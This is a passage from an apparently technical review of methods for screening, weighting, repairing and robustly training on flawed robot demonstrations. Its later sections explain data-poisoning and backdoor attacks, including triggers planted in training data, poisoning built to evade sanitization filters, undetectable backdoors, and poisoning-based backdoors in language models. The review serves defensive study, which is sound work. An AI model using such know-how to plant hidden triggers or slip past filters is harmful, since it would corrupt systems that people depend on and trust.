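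The early-release results varied less. The nearest-neighbour score recovered 12 of the 27 missing points, or about 45%, although Bedi describes this as a third. Agreement with the average path also detected the defect fairly well, but filtering with it barely helped. This is reasonable evidence that detection alone doesn't guarantee a better policy, though the two AUROCs differ and three seeds are few.

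The bowl-and-plate experiment produced a much more striking result. Bedi kept the 60 best-scoring demonstrations out of 80 and again used three seeds.

| Score used to filter | AUROC | Success |
|---|---|---|
| How late the gripper first opens | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Smoothness and gripper timing, averaged | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Agreement with the average clean path | 0.638 | 90.0% |
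| Smoothness | 0.447 | 63.3% |
| Isolation forest | 0.440 | 3.3% |
| Steadiness of the actions | 0.280 | 77.8% |
| None (all 80) | – | 3.3% |
| Perfect (the 16 good ones) | – | 93.3% |

Bedi concludes that detection accuracy does not predict how useful a score is for filtering, because the best detector led to a policy that succeeded only 13.3% of the time. The experiment can't support that conclusion. It kept 60 of 80 demonstrations, and 64 of the 80 were bad. Even a perfect ranking would have left 44 bad demonstrations among the 60, compared with an average of 48 if the 60 were chosen at random. Perfect detection could therefore lower contamination only from 80% to 73%.

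The AUROCs narrow the possibilities further. The 16 good and 64 bad demonstrations make 1,024 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.804 means that the good one scored higher in about 823 of them. If five good demonstrations had been among the 20 discarded, the good one could have scored higher in at most 779 pairs. Assuming no ties, filtering by gripper timing must therefore have kept at least 12 good demonstrations and between 44 and 48 bad ones. By the same reasoning, filtering by agreement with the clean path kept between 44 and 51 bad ones. The two sets had similar contamination rates, but their policies were 77 points apart, and the set that gave the worse policy may well have been the cleaner one.

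Something other than the number of bad demonstrations must explain most of that gap. The gripper opens or stays closed depending on whether the predicted command crosses a cut-off, so a small change in the data or the seed might switch the policy from nearly always dropping the bowl to nearly always holding it. Results with the steadiness score support this explanation, because the score tended to rank bad demonstrations above good ones, yet filtering with it raised success from 3.3% to 77.8%. A comparison with a random set of 60 demonstrations would have shown how much of this gain came from chance, but Bedi did not include one.

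The comparison was also uneven, because three of the scores, including the one that led to 90.0%, used clean demonstrations as a reference, while gripper timing did not. Bedi reports a rank correlation of −0.14 between AUROC and success, but the published figures give +0.07. With seven scores, a correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be distinguishable from zero, so neither value shows that AUROC and success are unrelated. Keeping 16 demonstrations instead of 60 would have been a fairer test, since a good ranking could then have removed most of the bad ones.

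*Phase-Localized Curation Does Not Help* has the same limitation. Bedi divided each recording into approach, descent, lift and transport, scored each phase with whichever score seemed to work best there, and averaged the four rankings. This was never the best way of filtering on any of the three tasks. Bedi's explanation is that the defect affected only the lift, so averaging diluted its effect on the ranking. Suppose a bad demonstration ranks in the 10th percentile on the lift and the 70th on the other three phases, while a good one ranks in the 90th on the lift and the 40th on the others. Their averages are 55 and 52.5, so the bad demonstration ranks higher.

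The explanation is plausible, but the results are too noisy to confirm it. On one task, scoring every phase the same way succeeded 48.0% of the time, against 22.7% for the phase-by-phase method, but a single seed at 93% accounts for much of the difference. Bedi also states that training without filtering gave single-digit success on every task, but the reported averages are 10.7%, 64.0% and 13.3%. The claim that no phase had the same best score on any two tasks is also wrong, because the published table shows that each phase has the same best score on two of the three tasks.

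### Wrong instructions

*Auditing Instruction-Trajectory Mismatches in Multimodal Robot Demonstrations* (Holk, Takanami and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a good ranking can go with a worse policy. The researchers studied correct demonstrations with wrong instructions, such as a recording of someone closing an oven labeled with the instruction to open it. In simulation, they planted wrong instructions in 30% of the data.

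On the LIBERO-10 tasks, an existing detector, LEMoN, had AUROCs of 0.936 and 0.996 for two patterns of planted errors. Policies trained after deleting what it flagged succeeded 17.0% of the time, compared with 51.0% without filtering. Each figure is an average over three seeds, and the intervals are far apart.

The most likely cause is a badly placed cut-off. LEMoN's F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, was only 0.635, although its AUROC was 0.996. Holk and colleagues describe a cut-off that flags 30% of the demonstrations, but that cut-off could not produce such a low F1 with such a high AUROC. If LEMoN caught every wrong instruction, it must have flagged about 65% of the data to get that F1, and deleting that much could easily explain the drop.

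The benefit of filtering also depends on whether the policy uses the information that was wrong. Holk and colleagues' own method, MMPF, predicts the task separately from each camera and from the robot's joint readings, then combines the predictions. It detected the errors on LIBERO-10 almost perfectly, but the policy's success rate hardly changed (51.2%). On LIBERO-Goal, the success rate rose from 58.7% to 77.5%. Their explanation is that in some sets a policy can guess the task from the objects in view and ignore the instruction, so wrong instructions do little harm.

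Accurate detection often helps. On robomimic's demonstrations of cans being placed or thrown, Lee and colleagues identified the failures almost perfectly and trained a much better policy. An engineer can expect a benefit when the errors harm the policy, the cut-off removes most of them, and enough good data remains.

### What to do with a flagged demonstration

Deleting a flagged demonstration is simple, but it discards whatever was good about the demonstration. Holk and colleagues compared deletion with correction on a real robot, again with 30% of the instructions wrong. Success was 73.8% with the data untouched, 78.8% after deleting the demonstrations MMPF flagged, and 90.0% after giving them the instructions MMPF suggested. With 80 rollouts each, the gain from deletion could be due to chance, but the gain from correction probably is not. Deletion seemed to hurt the placing stage in particular,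 where success was 50% with the untouched data, 40% after deletion and 65% after correction.

Correction works well here because the movements were right and there were only a few possible instructions. It is riskier when the flags or suggestions are unreliable. On another real dataset, confident learning suggested the right instruction for 67% of the errors it caught, and training on the data corrected this way gave 60.0% success, compared with 62.5% for the original data. In the earlier example with 10,000 demonstrations, automatically changing all 670 flagged labels would fix at most 180 errors and introduce 490 new ones. Wrong movements are harder to correct than wrong instructions because someone has to work out what the arm should have done.

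Cutting out the bad part of a recording is a good choice when the rest is useful. The main evidence is GiB's result on the real drawer task. But on a simulated mug task, Sojib and colleagues found that removing 30 or 40 subtasks made little difference, while removing 50 or 60 lowered success.

Many policies predict several actions at once, so joining the two ends of a recording after cutting out a segment would teach them a jump that never happened. The pipeline in *Innata-0* (2026) instead splits the recording into separate episodes at the cut and ensures that no prediction target crosses the gap. It keeps successful corrections after failed attempts, and it considers the task before treating jerky or motionless stretches as defects.

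Repair works better for perturbations than for structural errors. *AXIS* (2026) describes a system that collects demonstrations through a web browser, discards unusable recordings, and smooths borderline ones. Smoothing can remove a tremor, but it can't correct a mistake such as releasing an object too early. It can also blur the moment when the gripper closes, so *Innata-0* protects contacts and gripper movements from smoothing.

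When the evidence against a flagged demonstration is weak, giving it less weight is a compromise between keeping and deleting it. This loses less useful data than deletion if the flag is wrong, but a bad demonstration at half its usual weight still does some harm.

Asking the teacher can reveal things the recording doesn't show, such as whether they were avoiding an object outside the camera's view. It works best soon after the recording, while they remember what they were doing. But a saboteur can invent an excuse. No published study seems to have compared asking with the other options.

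If the flags cluster on one person or account, the engineer can keep everything from that source out of training until somebody has examined it. Suppose each of 100 honest operators recorded 100 demonstrations, and the screen wrongly flags 5% at random. About six operators would have nine or more flags, but there is about a 1% chance that any would have 15 or more. An operator with 15 flags therefore deserves a closer look. That many flags doesn't prove misconduct, since someone with an unusual but good method could collect just as many.

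Quarantined data can still be useful. *How to Better Train VLAs* (Wang, Chen et al., 2026) describes how NUS-CLEAR, the winning team in a robot-learning competition, set aside the shortest and longest 5% of roughly 100 demonstrations. Many of the long ones contained hesitation, and many of the short ones were incomplete. The team then chose the version of its policy that best predicted the actions in these demonstrations. This was meant to show when the policy had begun to overfit the small dataset, but it may also favour a version that predicts hesitation well. The team's win doesn't show whether this selection method helped.

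### Setting the cut-off from the costs

Many pipelines set cut-offs by convention. *Physical Words* (2026) starts from the 1st and 99th percentiles, which the engineers then adjust by hand. A percentile cut-off flags the same share of the data whether it contains many errors or none, so it makes more sense to base the cut-off on the consequences of missed errors and false alarms.

Let q be the probability that a particular demonstration is bad, M the cost of missing a bad one, and L the cost of losing a good one. Keeping the demonstration costs q × M on average, and deleting it costs (1 − q) × L. Deleting is therefore cheaper when

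q > L / (L + M)

If keeping a bad demonstration does nine times as much harm as deleting a good one, the engineer should delete any demonstration with more than a 10% chance of being bad.

The engineer can estimate q by sorting the demonstrations by score, dividing them into bands, and having someone review a sample from each. The table divides the earlier set of 10,000 this way, with L = 1 and M = 9. The last column gives the total cost of deleting that band and every band above it.

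| Score band | Demonstrations | Bad | Share bad | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 150 | 110 | 73% | 850 |
| Second worst | 200 | 50 | 25% | 550 |
| Third worst | 320 | 20 | 6% | 670 |
| The rest | 9,330 | 20 | 0.2% | 9,800 |

Deleting nothing would result in a loss of 1,800. The best choice is to delete the two worst bands and keep the third, where only 6% of the demonstrations are bad. Across all three bands, 27% are bad, well above the 10% threshold for deletion, so an engineer who looked only at that overall figure would delete the third band too.

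Human review can lower the total cost further. Suppose reviewing a demonstration costs 0.3 on the same scale and the reviewer is always right. Reviewing the second band costs 60, compared with 150 for deleting it, and reviewing the third costs 96, compared with 180 for keeping it. Deleting the worst band costs slightly less than reviewing it. Deleting it, reviewing the next two bands and keeping the rest lowers the total from 550 to 376.

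Retraining experiments can measure how much each kind of mistake lowers the success rate. If adding 20 planted errors lowers success by 9 points and removing 200 good demonstrations lowers it by 10, a missed error lowers it by 0.45 points on average and a lost good demonstration by 0.05, which gives the ratio of nine used here. Losing one of three recoveries probably does far more harm than losing one of 3,000 ordinary grasps, so an engineer should estimate L separately for rare behaviour, or send all of it to a reviewer. The harm per planted trigger isn't constant, as the 250-document result shows, so the cut-off for triggers should depend on how many could remain in the data.

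## Training so that undetected errors do less damage

Even a well-chosen cut-off leaves some bad demonstrations in the data. In the hypothetical set of 10,000, the cheapest cut-off left 40 for the policy to copy. An engineer can reduce the harm from these by giving doubtful examples less weight, by using a loss function that limits how much a few bad examples can affect training, or by training many models on separate parts of the data and combining their outputs by vote.

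### Weighting by estimated quality

Ordinary behaviour cloning counts every recorded step equally. Weighted cloning multiplies each step's loss by a number w:

loss = average of w(s, a) × (−log π(a | s))

If w is always 0 or 1, this is the same as filtering. With values in between, the difficulty is finding a reliable source for the weights.

Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, proposed getting the weights from people. A judge gives each step a confidence score r, the probability that it came from the best demonstrator. Judges don't need to be able to do the task, just as basketball fans don't need to play well to recognise a bad pass. The right weight is r / α, where α is the share of the data that the best demonstrator supplied. Suppose α is one third and a certain step makes up 6% of the best demonstrator's steps but 1.5% of everyone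 else's. The step then makes up 3% of the whole set, and two thirds of its occurrences come from the best demonstrator, so r is 2/3. Its weight is (2/3) / (1/3), or 2, which raises its share from 3% to the best demonstrator's 6%.

Only 20% of the steps in the experiments had scores, and a classifier predicted scores for the rest. A second version of the method needs no classifier. It mixes the learner's behaviour with steps that the judges rated as bad, and trains the learner until the mixture looks like the full dataset. Since the low-rated steps already account for the bad part of the dataset, the learner's behaviour has to match the best demonstrator's. This version learned more slowly but ended up with better policies. Both versions clearly beat training without scores on simulated walking robots, though the gain was smaller on one of the robots.

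Those scores came from a classifier trained on the demonstrations, not from human judges. The researchers tested robustness by adding random noise to the classifier's output, which is an easier test than a misconception shared by all the judges. Real scores remain scarce, so *Imitation Learning from Purified Demonstrations* (2023) had to use each demonstrator's normalised reward instead when comparing its method with these. Both versions also need the learner to practise in the environment, so they don't suit an engineer who has only recordings.

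A trusted set of demonstrations can replace the scores. DWBC (Xu, Zhan, Yin and Qin, 2022) trains a discriminator to tell trusted steps from the rest and uses its output to set the weights. According to *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), the discriminator becomes biased when the trusted set is much smaller than the other data, as it usually is. With 10 trusted recordings among 1,000, a discriminator that labels every step untrusted is right about 99% of the time. The paper's method adds a regularisation term to the discriminator's training to counter this bias.

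The other weakness, which trusted sets also have in screening, is that good actions get low weights in situations the set doesn't cover, such as recoveries. *Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations via Meta-Learning An Action Ranker* (2024) argues for weighting by advantage instead, meaning how much better an action is than the usual one in the same situation. Recordings don't show the advantage, so the method trains a network to rank actions and adjusts the weights to produce a better policy.

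### Estimating each teacher's skill

When the data record who gave each demonstration, an engineer can estimate skill without scores or a trusted set. Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extended the idea behind the Dawid–Skene method from labels to actions. Their method, ILEED, gives teacher i a skill ρ between 0 and 1. When there is a fixed list of possible actions, it assumes that the teacher acts according to

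πᵢ(a | s) = ρ × π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ) / number of actions

where π\* is the ideal policy. With two possible gripper commands, one of which is right, a teacher with a skill of 0.9 gives the right command 95% of the time and a teacher with a skill of 0.2 gives it 60% of the time. For continuous actions, low skill widens the spread around the ideal action. Training looks for the policy and the skills that together make the recorded actions most probable. Skill can also vary with the situation, so that someone can be good at grasping and poor at placing.

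The formula models poor skill as randomness, so it cannot represent a teacher who always opens the gripper too early. The closest fit is a skill of 0, which represents random guessing. This is harmless if most of the other teachers are right, because a teacher with a skill of 0 has no influence on the policy.

ILEED did well in a simple simulated world where the bad teachers really were random. With one competent teacher among ten, it scored 0.91 on an obstacle-avoidance task, out of a maximum of about 1, while plain cloning scored 0.18. The results on robomimic's Square task, with human operators, are harder to interpret.

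| Square recordings used | Cloning with memory | ILEED |
|---|---|---|
| Worse operators only | 39.3% | 46.7% |
| Okay operators only | 45.3% | 53.3% |
| Better operators only | 66.0% | 72.7% |
| Worse and better | 73.3% | 77.3% |
| All six operators | 78.0% | 78.0% |

In the table, ILEED's gains are largest within a single tier, which has only two operators of similar skill, and there is no gain on the full set, where skill varies most. If ILEED worked by discounting weak operators, the pattern should be the reverse. Some of the differences may be chance, since each figure averages three training runs, or something else about the training may have helped.

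There is better evidence that the skill estimates themselves are informative. Beliaev and colleagues applied ILEED to chess endgames from about ten million online games, sorting the players into five groups by rating. The estimated skills rose with rating, from 0.9207 for the weakest group to 0.9329 for the strongest, though the top two groups were almost level.

ILEED can also combine the strengths of teachers who are good at different tasks. In a test with three simulated teachers, each expert at one of three tasks and nearly random at the other two, its policy scored 0.70, while the best teacher scored 0.44. When all three teachers were expert at all three tasks, the policy scored 0.89, slightly below the teachers' 0.94.

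### Weights from coordinated movement

*SynIL* (Tanaka, Kutsuzawa and colleagues, 2026) needs no scores, trusted set or operator names. It relies on a finding from neuroscience that skilled people move their joints in a few coordinated patterns, called synergies. SynIL cuts each recording into short stretches, 20 steps long on robomimic, and measures how much of the variation in each stretch one pattern can explain, then two, and so on. The average of these figures is the synergy level. With only two measurements, two patterns explain all the variation, so a stretch in which one pattern explains 95% scores (0.95 + 1) / 2, or 0.975, and one in which it explains 55% scores 0.775. A small bonus for movement stops the method from favouring an arm that stays still.

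A network then converts the scores into a reward for each step. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns from recordings and rewards without new practice, uses these rewards to estimate each step's advantage. The step's weight is e^(3 × advantage), so a step with an advantage of 0.5 counts about 4.5 times as much as an average one, and a step with an advantage of −0.5 counts about a fifth as much. The advantage also depends on what happens later, so a well-coordinated movement can still get a low weight if it doesn't help complete the task.

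When trained on all 300 recordings, SynIL succeeded 94.0% of the time on Can, compared with 56.7% for plain cloning, and 49.3% of the time on Square, compared with 24.0%. But the robomimic policy with memory reached 78.0% on the same Square recordings without any weighting, although that figure is its best rate at any point in training. A better policy may therefore reduce the damage from bad demonstrations more than better weighting of the demonstrations does.

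SynIL also did worse than plain cloning on one of nine simulated locomotion datasets. Tanaka and colleagues acknowledge that a repeated failure can be well coordinated and that a successful recovery may not be. They also tuned the movement bonus by hand to match the true rewards, but someone with only recordings wouldn't have those rewards.

### Repairing noisy steps

A low weight wastes whatever was right about a step. Chen, Yong and Sun (2025), in *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning with Diffusion Models*, try to repair it instead. Their method, DMDR, has four steps:

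1. Compress the recorded situations and actions with two separate autoencoders, and give each item a local outlier factor, which is high when an item has a sparser neighbourhood than its neighbours do. Call the better half of the situations clean, and likewise the better half of the actions.
2. Using only the steps in which both parts are clean, train one diffusion model to restore a noisy action from its situation and another to restore a noisy situation from its action.
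3. For each step with one suspect part, estimate how much noise that part contains. Keep it as it is if the estimate is low, and otherwise use the clean part to restore it.
4. Discard the steps in which both parts are suspect, and train a policy on the rest.

In the main test, a simulated arm had to pick up an object and raise it to a target. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations. The researchers added noise to a random 20% of the situations and, independently, to 20% of the actions. The table gives success rates for plain cloning.

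| Type of noise | Without repair | After DMDR |
|---|---|---|
| Bell-shaped | 44.4% | 90.5% |
| Uniform | 74.8% | 72.0% |
| Bell-shaped, shifted by 0.4 | 8.8% | 76.4% |
| Uniform, shifted by 0.4 | 0.0% | 35.8% |

Uniform noise is spread evenly, so it creates few sparse spots for the outlier factor to detect. The gains were smaller on other tasks, such as from 68.0% to 79.6% for pushing an object and from 45.6% to 51.7% for turning a block in a robot hand. Repair helped a diffusion policy most, raising its success at picking from 25.8% to 97.4%.

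The results depend heavily on how much of the data the first step labels as clean. The success rate was 87.8% when it labeled 60% as clean, 90.5% at 50%, and 32.6% at 40%. The default of 50% was the best setting on this task, and it assumes that at least half the data really are clean.

Of the errors tested, the shifted noise is the closest to a structural one, but it affected random steps, so most of the data still showed the right action. DMDR's first step would probably miss an early release, because the method judges actions separately from situations and opening the gripper is a normal action on its own. Chen, Yong and Sun say that the method doesn't correct demonstrations that are poor but free of noise. It is best understood as a way to clean up data corrupted by faulty sensors and motors.

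### Medians instead of means

Robust statistics can limit the effect of bad examples without identifying them. Suppose ten operators record the same movement, nine at 1.0 and one, by mistake, at 11. The mean is 2.0. If we instead divide the values at random into five pairs and average each pair, four of the averages are 1.0 and the fifth is 6.0. The median of these averages is 1.0, and it would still be 1.0 if the mistaken value were 11,000.

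This estimate, called the median of means, fails when most of the groups contain a bad value. If three values of 11 fall in three different pairs, the pair averages are 1, 1, 6, 6 and 6. The median is then 6.0, which is worse than the ordinary mean of 4.0. Random pairing produces this result two times in three. Otherwise, two of the bad values share a pair and the median stays at 1.0.

Smaller groups are safer because a smaller share of them can contain a bad example. If a share ε of the examples is bad and each group has b members, that share is at most ε × b. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) requires b to be no more than 1 / (3ε), so at least two thirds of the groups contain no bad examples. Pairs are therefore acceptable if 10% of the examples are bad, but not if 30% are. Groups of one would tolerate the most errors, but a policy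 that minimised the median of single losses could ignore almost half of the examples, including all the difficult ones.

Their method, robust behaviour cloning, applies the median to losses rather than actions. It trains a policy π against a rival π′:

minimise over π, maximise over π′: median over groups of [loss(π) − loss(π′)]

At each training step, the program divides the data into new random groups, finds the group with the median difference, and uses only that group to improve both policies. The rival gets better by finding weaknesses in π, so π can do well only by approaching the expert. Neither policy gains much by fitting a few corrupted groups, because those groups don't move the median far.

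The guarantee concerns the average squared distance between the learned policy and the expert, where distance means the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any set of actions. With high probability, this average is at most a constant times

log(number of candidate policies / δ) / N + τ

where N is the number of recorded steps and δ sets how often the bound may fail. The first term shrinks as data accumulate, exactly as it does for cloning on clean data. The second, τ, is the value that the training objective finally reaches. It includes a part roughly proportional to the corruption, so more data alone can't bring the bound to zero. The proof also assumes a finite list of candidate policies that includes the expert's own.

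Liu and colleagues tested their method on four simulated walking and running robots, with 60,000 recorded steps, replacing up to 20% of the actions with extreme or random values. The method earned nearly as much reward as cloning on clean data. Plain cloning did far worse and didn't recover when they added more data. The method also beat an earlier one that weights each step by how probable its action was under the previous version of the policy. That weighting can reinforce errors, because a corrupted step that the policy has begun to learn gets more weight in the next round.

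The guarantee doesn't rule out backdoors, even though its definition of corruption lets an attacker change any steps in any way, within the allowed share. The bound applies to an average over situations that the expert visits, and a trigger patch appears in none of them, so a policy with a working backdoor could still satisfy it. The experiments corrupted steps at random and didn't include an attack designed against this method.

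### Voting among separately trained models

Voting can guarantee that a limited number of added demonstrations won't change the action chosen in a particular situation, even one containing a trigger. Suppose an engineer divides the demonstrations into 51 parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every action. As the car approaches a pedestrian, 34 models vote to brake and 17 to accelerate. Each demonstration an attacker adds falls into one part, so it can change only one model's vote. Eight added demonstrations can at worst turn 34–17 into 26–25, and the car still brakes. A ninth could reverse the decision. In general, K added demonstrations can't change the action if the winning margin is more than 2K votes.

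*COPA* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2022) developed this technique for offline reinforcement learning. The reasoning does not depend on how training works, so it applies equally to behaviour cloning with a fixed list of actions. The part that a recording goes into must depend only on the recording itself, for example on its hash. Otherwise, adding one recording might reshuffle all the others. Replacing a recording counts as two changes, because the original leaves one part and the new version may go into another. The 34–17 vote therefore survives eight additions or removals but only four replacements.

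The engineer sees only the votes of models trained on the possibly poisoned data, but the same argument can be used to infer from those votes what models trained on the clean data would have chosen. If the observed vote is 34–17 and the attacker made no more than eight additions, the clean-data models would have chosen the same action, though that action may still be wrong.

However, each model learns from a small fraction of the data. Dividing robomimic's 300 Square recordings into 51 parts would leave about six for each model, on a task where removing almost any demonstration hurt performance. Weaker models also disagree more, which narrows the margins. Using fewer parts gives better models but fewer votes. In the COPA experiments, the larger number of parts, 50, gave stronger guarantees.

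Even when all 51 models agree, the guarantee covers only 25 added examples. Covering the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues planted would take at least 501 models, and training that many large language models is hardly practical. The guarantee also fails when mistakes are common. If 2% of 10,000 recordings are careless, each of the 51 parts contains about four of them, and every model may be affected.

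A collector could limit a saboteur's influence by putting all of each contributor's recordings in the same part, instead of assigning recordings individually. One saboteur could then change only one vote, however many recordings they supplied, unless they used several accounts.

### From one action to a whole episode

A guarantee for one action can leave the rest of the task unprotected. Suppose a run has 100 steps, and the vote would withstand eight added recordings at 97 of them but only two at the remaining three steps. An attacker who adds three recordings may change the action at one of those three steps. The policy then enters situations that never came up in the original run, where nobody has counted the votes. The same three recordings can also affect every step, because the same altered models vote each time.

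Wu, Li and colleagues call these weak points bottleneck states. In the game of Pong, one wrong move as the ball reaches the paddle can lose the round. To find a guaranteed minimum reward for a whole episode, their algorithm works out which actions an attacker could cause at each step, follows every resulting path, and reports the lowest total reward. With two possible actions per step, twenty steps can produce up to about a million paths. The search also assumes that the same action in the same situation always has the same result, which is true in some simulators but not for a robot arm handling a slippery cup.

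Pooling votes from the last few steps can widen narrow margins. This helped in Freeway, a game where the right action seldom changes between steps, but it often did worse than ordinary voting in Breakout and a driving simulator. Pooling would probably also work poorly for grasping, because the gripper has to close at a particular moment and the earlier votes would favour keeping it open.

### When tolerance is enough

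Tolerating errors can replace detecting them when the errors are few and scattered, and good demonstrations of the same situations outnumber them. For example, there is little benefit in identifying every frame made jittery by a sensor glitch among a million frames, and a robust loss or a repair step may handle them with little effort. None of these methods can help when most demonstrators make the same error.

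A training method that tolerates errors can hide a source that is still producing them. An operator who releases objects too early will keep doing so, and a method that absorbs the first fifty bad recordings gives no warning that more are coming. The failure can then be abrupt, as in the example with pairs, where the estimate was exactly right with one bad value and usually far off with three. The recordings also remain after the policy is gone, and another team may later train on them with an ordinary loss. The same risk applies to comparisons whose errors a corrected loss had cancelled out.

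An engineer can avoid much of this by keeping the evidence that tolerant training produces. A low skill estimate for an operator is a reason to watch some of that person's recordings, and a long list of repaired frames from one robot is a reason to check its sensors. Votes could also help trace a backdoor. If 510 recordings are divided evenly among 51 models and five of the models behave strangely when a certain object is in view, the planted recordings are probably among the 50 that those five learned from.

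## What inspection of the data cannot find

Every screen described so far relies on an assumption that can't be verified from the recordings, such as that most teachers are right or that planted examples look different from the rest. If the assumption is false, a better algorithm or a larger dataset won't help. Information from outside the data often helps, and sometimes a small amount is enough.

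### When most teachers make the same mistake

Suppose 100 operators each record a robot putting a cup on a shelf. Sixty put the cup upside down and 40 put it upright. Either cups belong upright and 60 operators misread the instructions, or cups belong upside down and 40 did. The recordings are the same in both cases, so a method that uses only the recordings must give the same answer in both, and that answer is wrong in one of them.

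Most methods would flag the 40 recordings, because they treat the most common behaviour as normal. This assumption is explicit in robust statistics. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc et al., 2023) describes the field's classical setting as one where most of the data come from the true distribution and an adversary chose the rest. If cups belong upright, the 40 flagged recordings are the correct ones, and deleting them raises the contamination rate from 60% to 100%.

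Erroneous demonstrations are unlikely to form a majority if operators err independently, but an ambiguous guideline can mislead most operators at once, and reviewers too. A mistake that is rare overall can also be the majority in one situation. Suppose 50 of 1,000 demonstrations involve a wine glass, and in 30 of those the gripper closes on the fragile rim. Only 3% of all demonstrations are bad, but a screen that compares similar situations will tend to flag the 20 correct grips.

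The engineer needs little information to fix this, because the data already fall into two groups and the only question is which one is right. One reliable judgment of a recording from each group is enough. A trusted set can provide this if it includes a wine glass. A recorded outcome can too, but only if it reflects the error. For example, a check that the cup is on the shelf would pass all 100 recordings.

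### A planted pattern can look like a natural one

The same files could result from an attack or from ordinary recording conditions. Suppose 20 recordings show a red mug on the table, and in each of them the operator puts the object down on the left. An attacker may have arranged this so that the mug becomes a trigger, or the operators may have recorded all 20 in a kitchen that had a red mug and more space on the left.

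Khaddaj and colleagues demonstrated the problem by pasting computer-generated hats onto ImageNet photographs of cats and leaving the labels unchanged. Models trained on these data were more likely to predict "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. The labels were still correct, and a clean dataset could also contain a few cats in hats. Some triggers work without anyone planting them. For example, adding a small tennis ball to an ordinary picture can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

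Khaddaj and colleagues conclude that any defence has to assume something about the attack or the clean data. The table lists the assumptions they found in existing defences.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Planted and clean examples look different inside the network | An attacker who knows about the defence makes them look alike |
| The trigger has a certain form, such as a small change to the image | The trigger is an ordinary object, such as a hat |
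| Planted examples don't help the model on clean data | A clean-label attack uses examples that also teach something true |
| Patterns with more examples than the attacker can plant are enough to do the task well | The task also depends on rare patterns |

The last assumption underlies guarantees based on voting.

Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Suppose k training examples have a feature, and let g(k) be the trained model's average output (such as its margin in favour of an example's label) on examples with that feature. The feature's strength is g(k + 1) − g(k), the effect of one more example. They reason that a stronger feature would make a better trigger, so a defence would have no reason to flag the weaker one instead. They report that the resulting detector works against a variety of standard attacks on images.

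Assuming that the strongest feature in the data is the poison seems riskier for demonstrations than for images. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, because each added picture quickly improves accuracy on that breed. Recoveries from mistakes may well be strong features for the same reason, and red lights may be too in driving data. Deleting every example with the strongest feature could remove the demonstrations the policy most needs.

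Somebody is more likely to have planted the pattern if all 20 recordings with the mug came from one contributor than if 15 people supplied them. But the engineer doesn't always have to know which explanation is right. Anyone who understands the task knows that a mug shouldn't determine where the object goes, and can ask for new recordings in which the mug is present and the object goes on the right. These would weaken the pattern either way.

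### An attacker who knows the filter

An attacker who knows a filter's rule can check each example against the rule before submitting it, so the filter protects the system only if examples that pass can't do much harm.

Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed poisoning attacks on text classifiers to evade five automatic filters, including ones based on training loss, distance to the nearest neighbours and distance from the average example of each class. Despite the filters, adding 3% poisoned data raised the error rate from 3% to 24% on spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews. The older attacks they tried, which were designed without filters in mind, all failed. Success against published attacks is therefore weak evidence that a filter will stop an attacker who adapts to it.

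Inspection can miss planted examples partly because several of them can make one another look normal. They also may not have a high loss once the model has trained on them.

The conditions favoured the attacker, who knew the clean training data, the test data and the defender's whole procedure. The classifiers were linear, far simpler than a robot policy. No person reviewed the data, and Koh and colleagues acknowledge that an expert might have found some of the poisoned text odd. The argument still applies to demonstrations, although the percentages may not.

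The defender needs a reference that the attacker can't see or influence, such as a private set of trusted demonstrations. If the filter is fitted to that set instead of the submitted data, planted examples can no longer change what counts as normal. The attacker could still submit harmful examples that resemble the trusted ones, so it is still useful to limit how many demonstrations each person can submit. With a limit of 50, an attacker would need six people or six accounts to add 300 demonstrations to a set of 10,000, or 3%.

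### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that some backdoors are undetectable, but the scope of the proof matters. Their example is a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company keeps a secret key, with which it can make a tiny change to any application so that the model approves it. There are two main results:

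- If the bank can only query the model, the company can hide a backdoor in any model at all. The construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a key can produce but that anyone can check. Even somebody who could query both the clean and the altered model would have no feasible way to find an input on which they differ.
- If the bank can also inspect the model's parameters and training data, the proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with a single hidden layer of random units. The company trains honestly on honest data and tampers only with the random numbers used in training.

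Both results assume that certain mathematical problems are too hard for any efficient algorithm, as most modern cryptography does.

The theorem therefore concerns a dishonest trainer. In the second result the data are clean, so even a perfect inspection would find nothing. A dishonest teacher, who can only contribute demonstrations, has much less power. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that backdoors planted by poisoning the data would probably be detectable, since methods such as spectral signatures exist.

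Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, gives a more precise result about dishonest teachers. It applies when the rule that decides what counts as a trigger reaches the model only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The argument is short:

1. The attacker supplies some number of examples, with labels that depend on whether the trigger is present.
2. Training on them produces a model that recognises the trigger.
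3. Training is therefore a way to learn the trigger's rule from that many examples.
4. A defender with as many examples, marked as triggered or not, can do the same.

A rule that is too hard for any defender to learn this way is also too hard for an attacker to plant. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters were consistent with this: the attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

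This result is of limited help to someone screening a dataset, because step 4 requires knowing which examples were planted, and the screener has all of them but doesn't know which they are. Kaneko also points out that reconstructing a trigger's rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists. Although the result rules out cryptographic hiding by a teacher who works only through labels, a backdoor could still happen to defeat the available tests.

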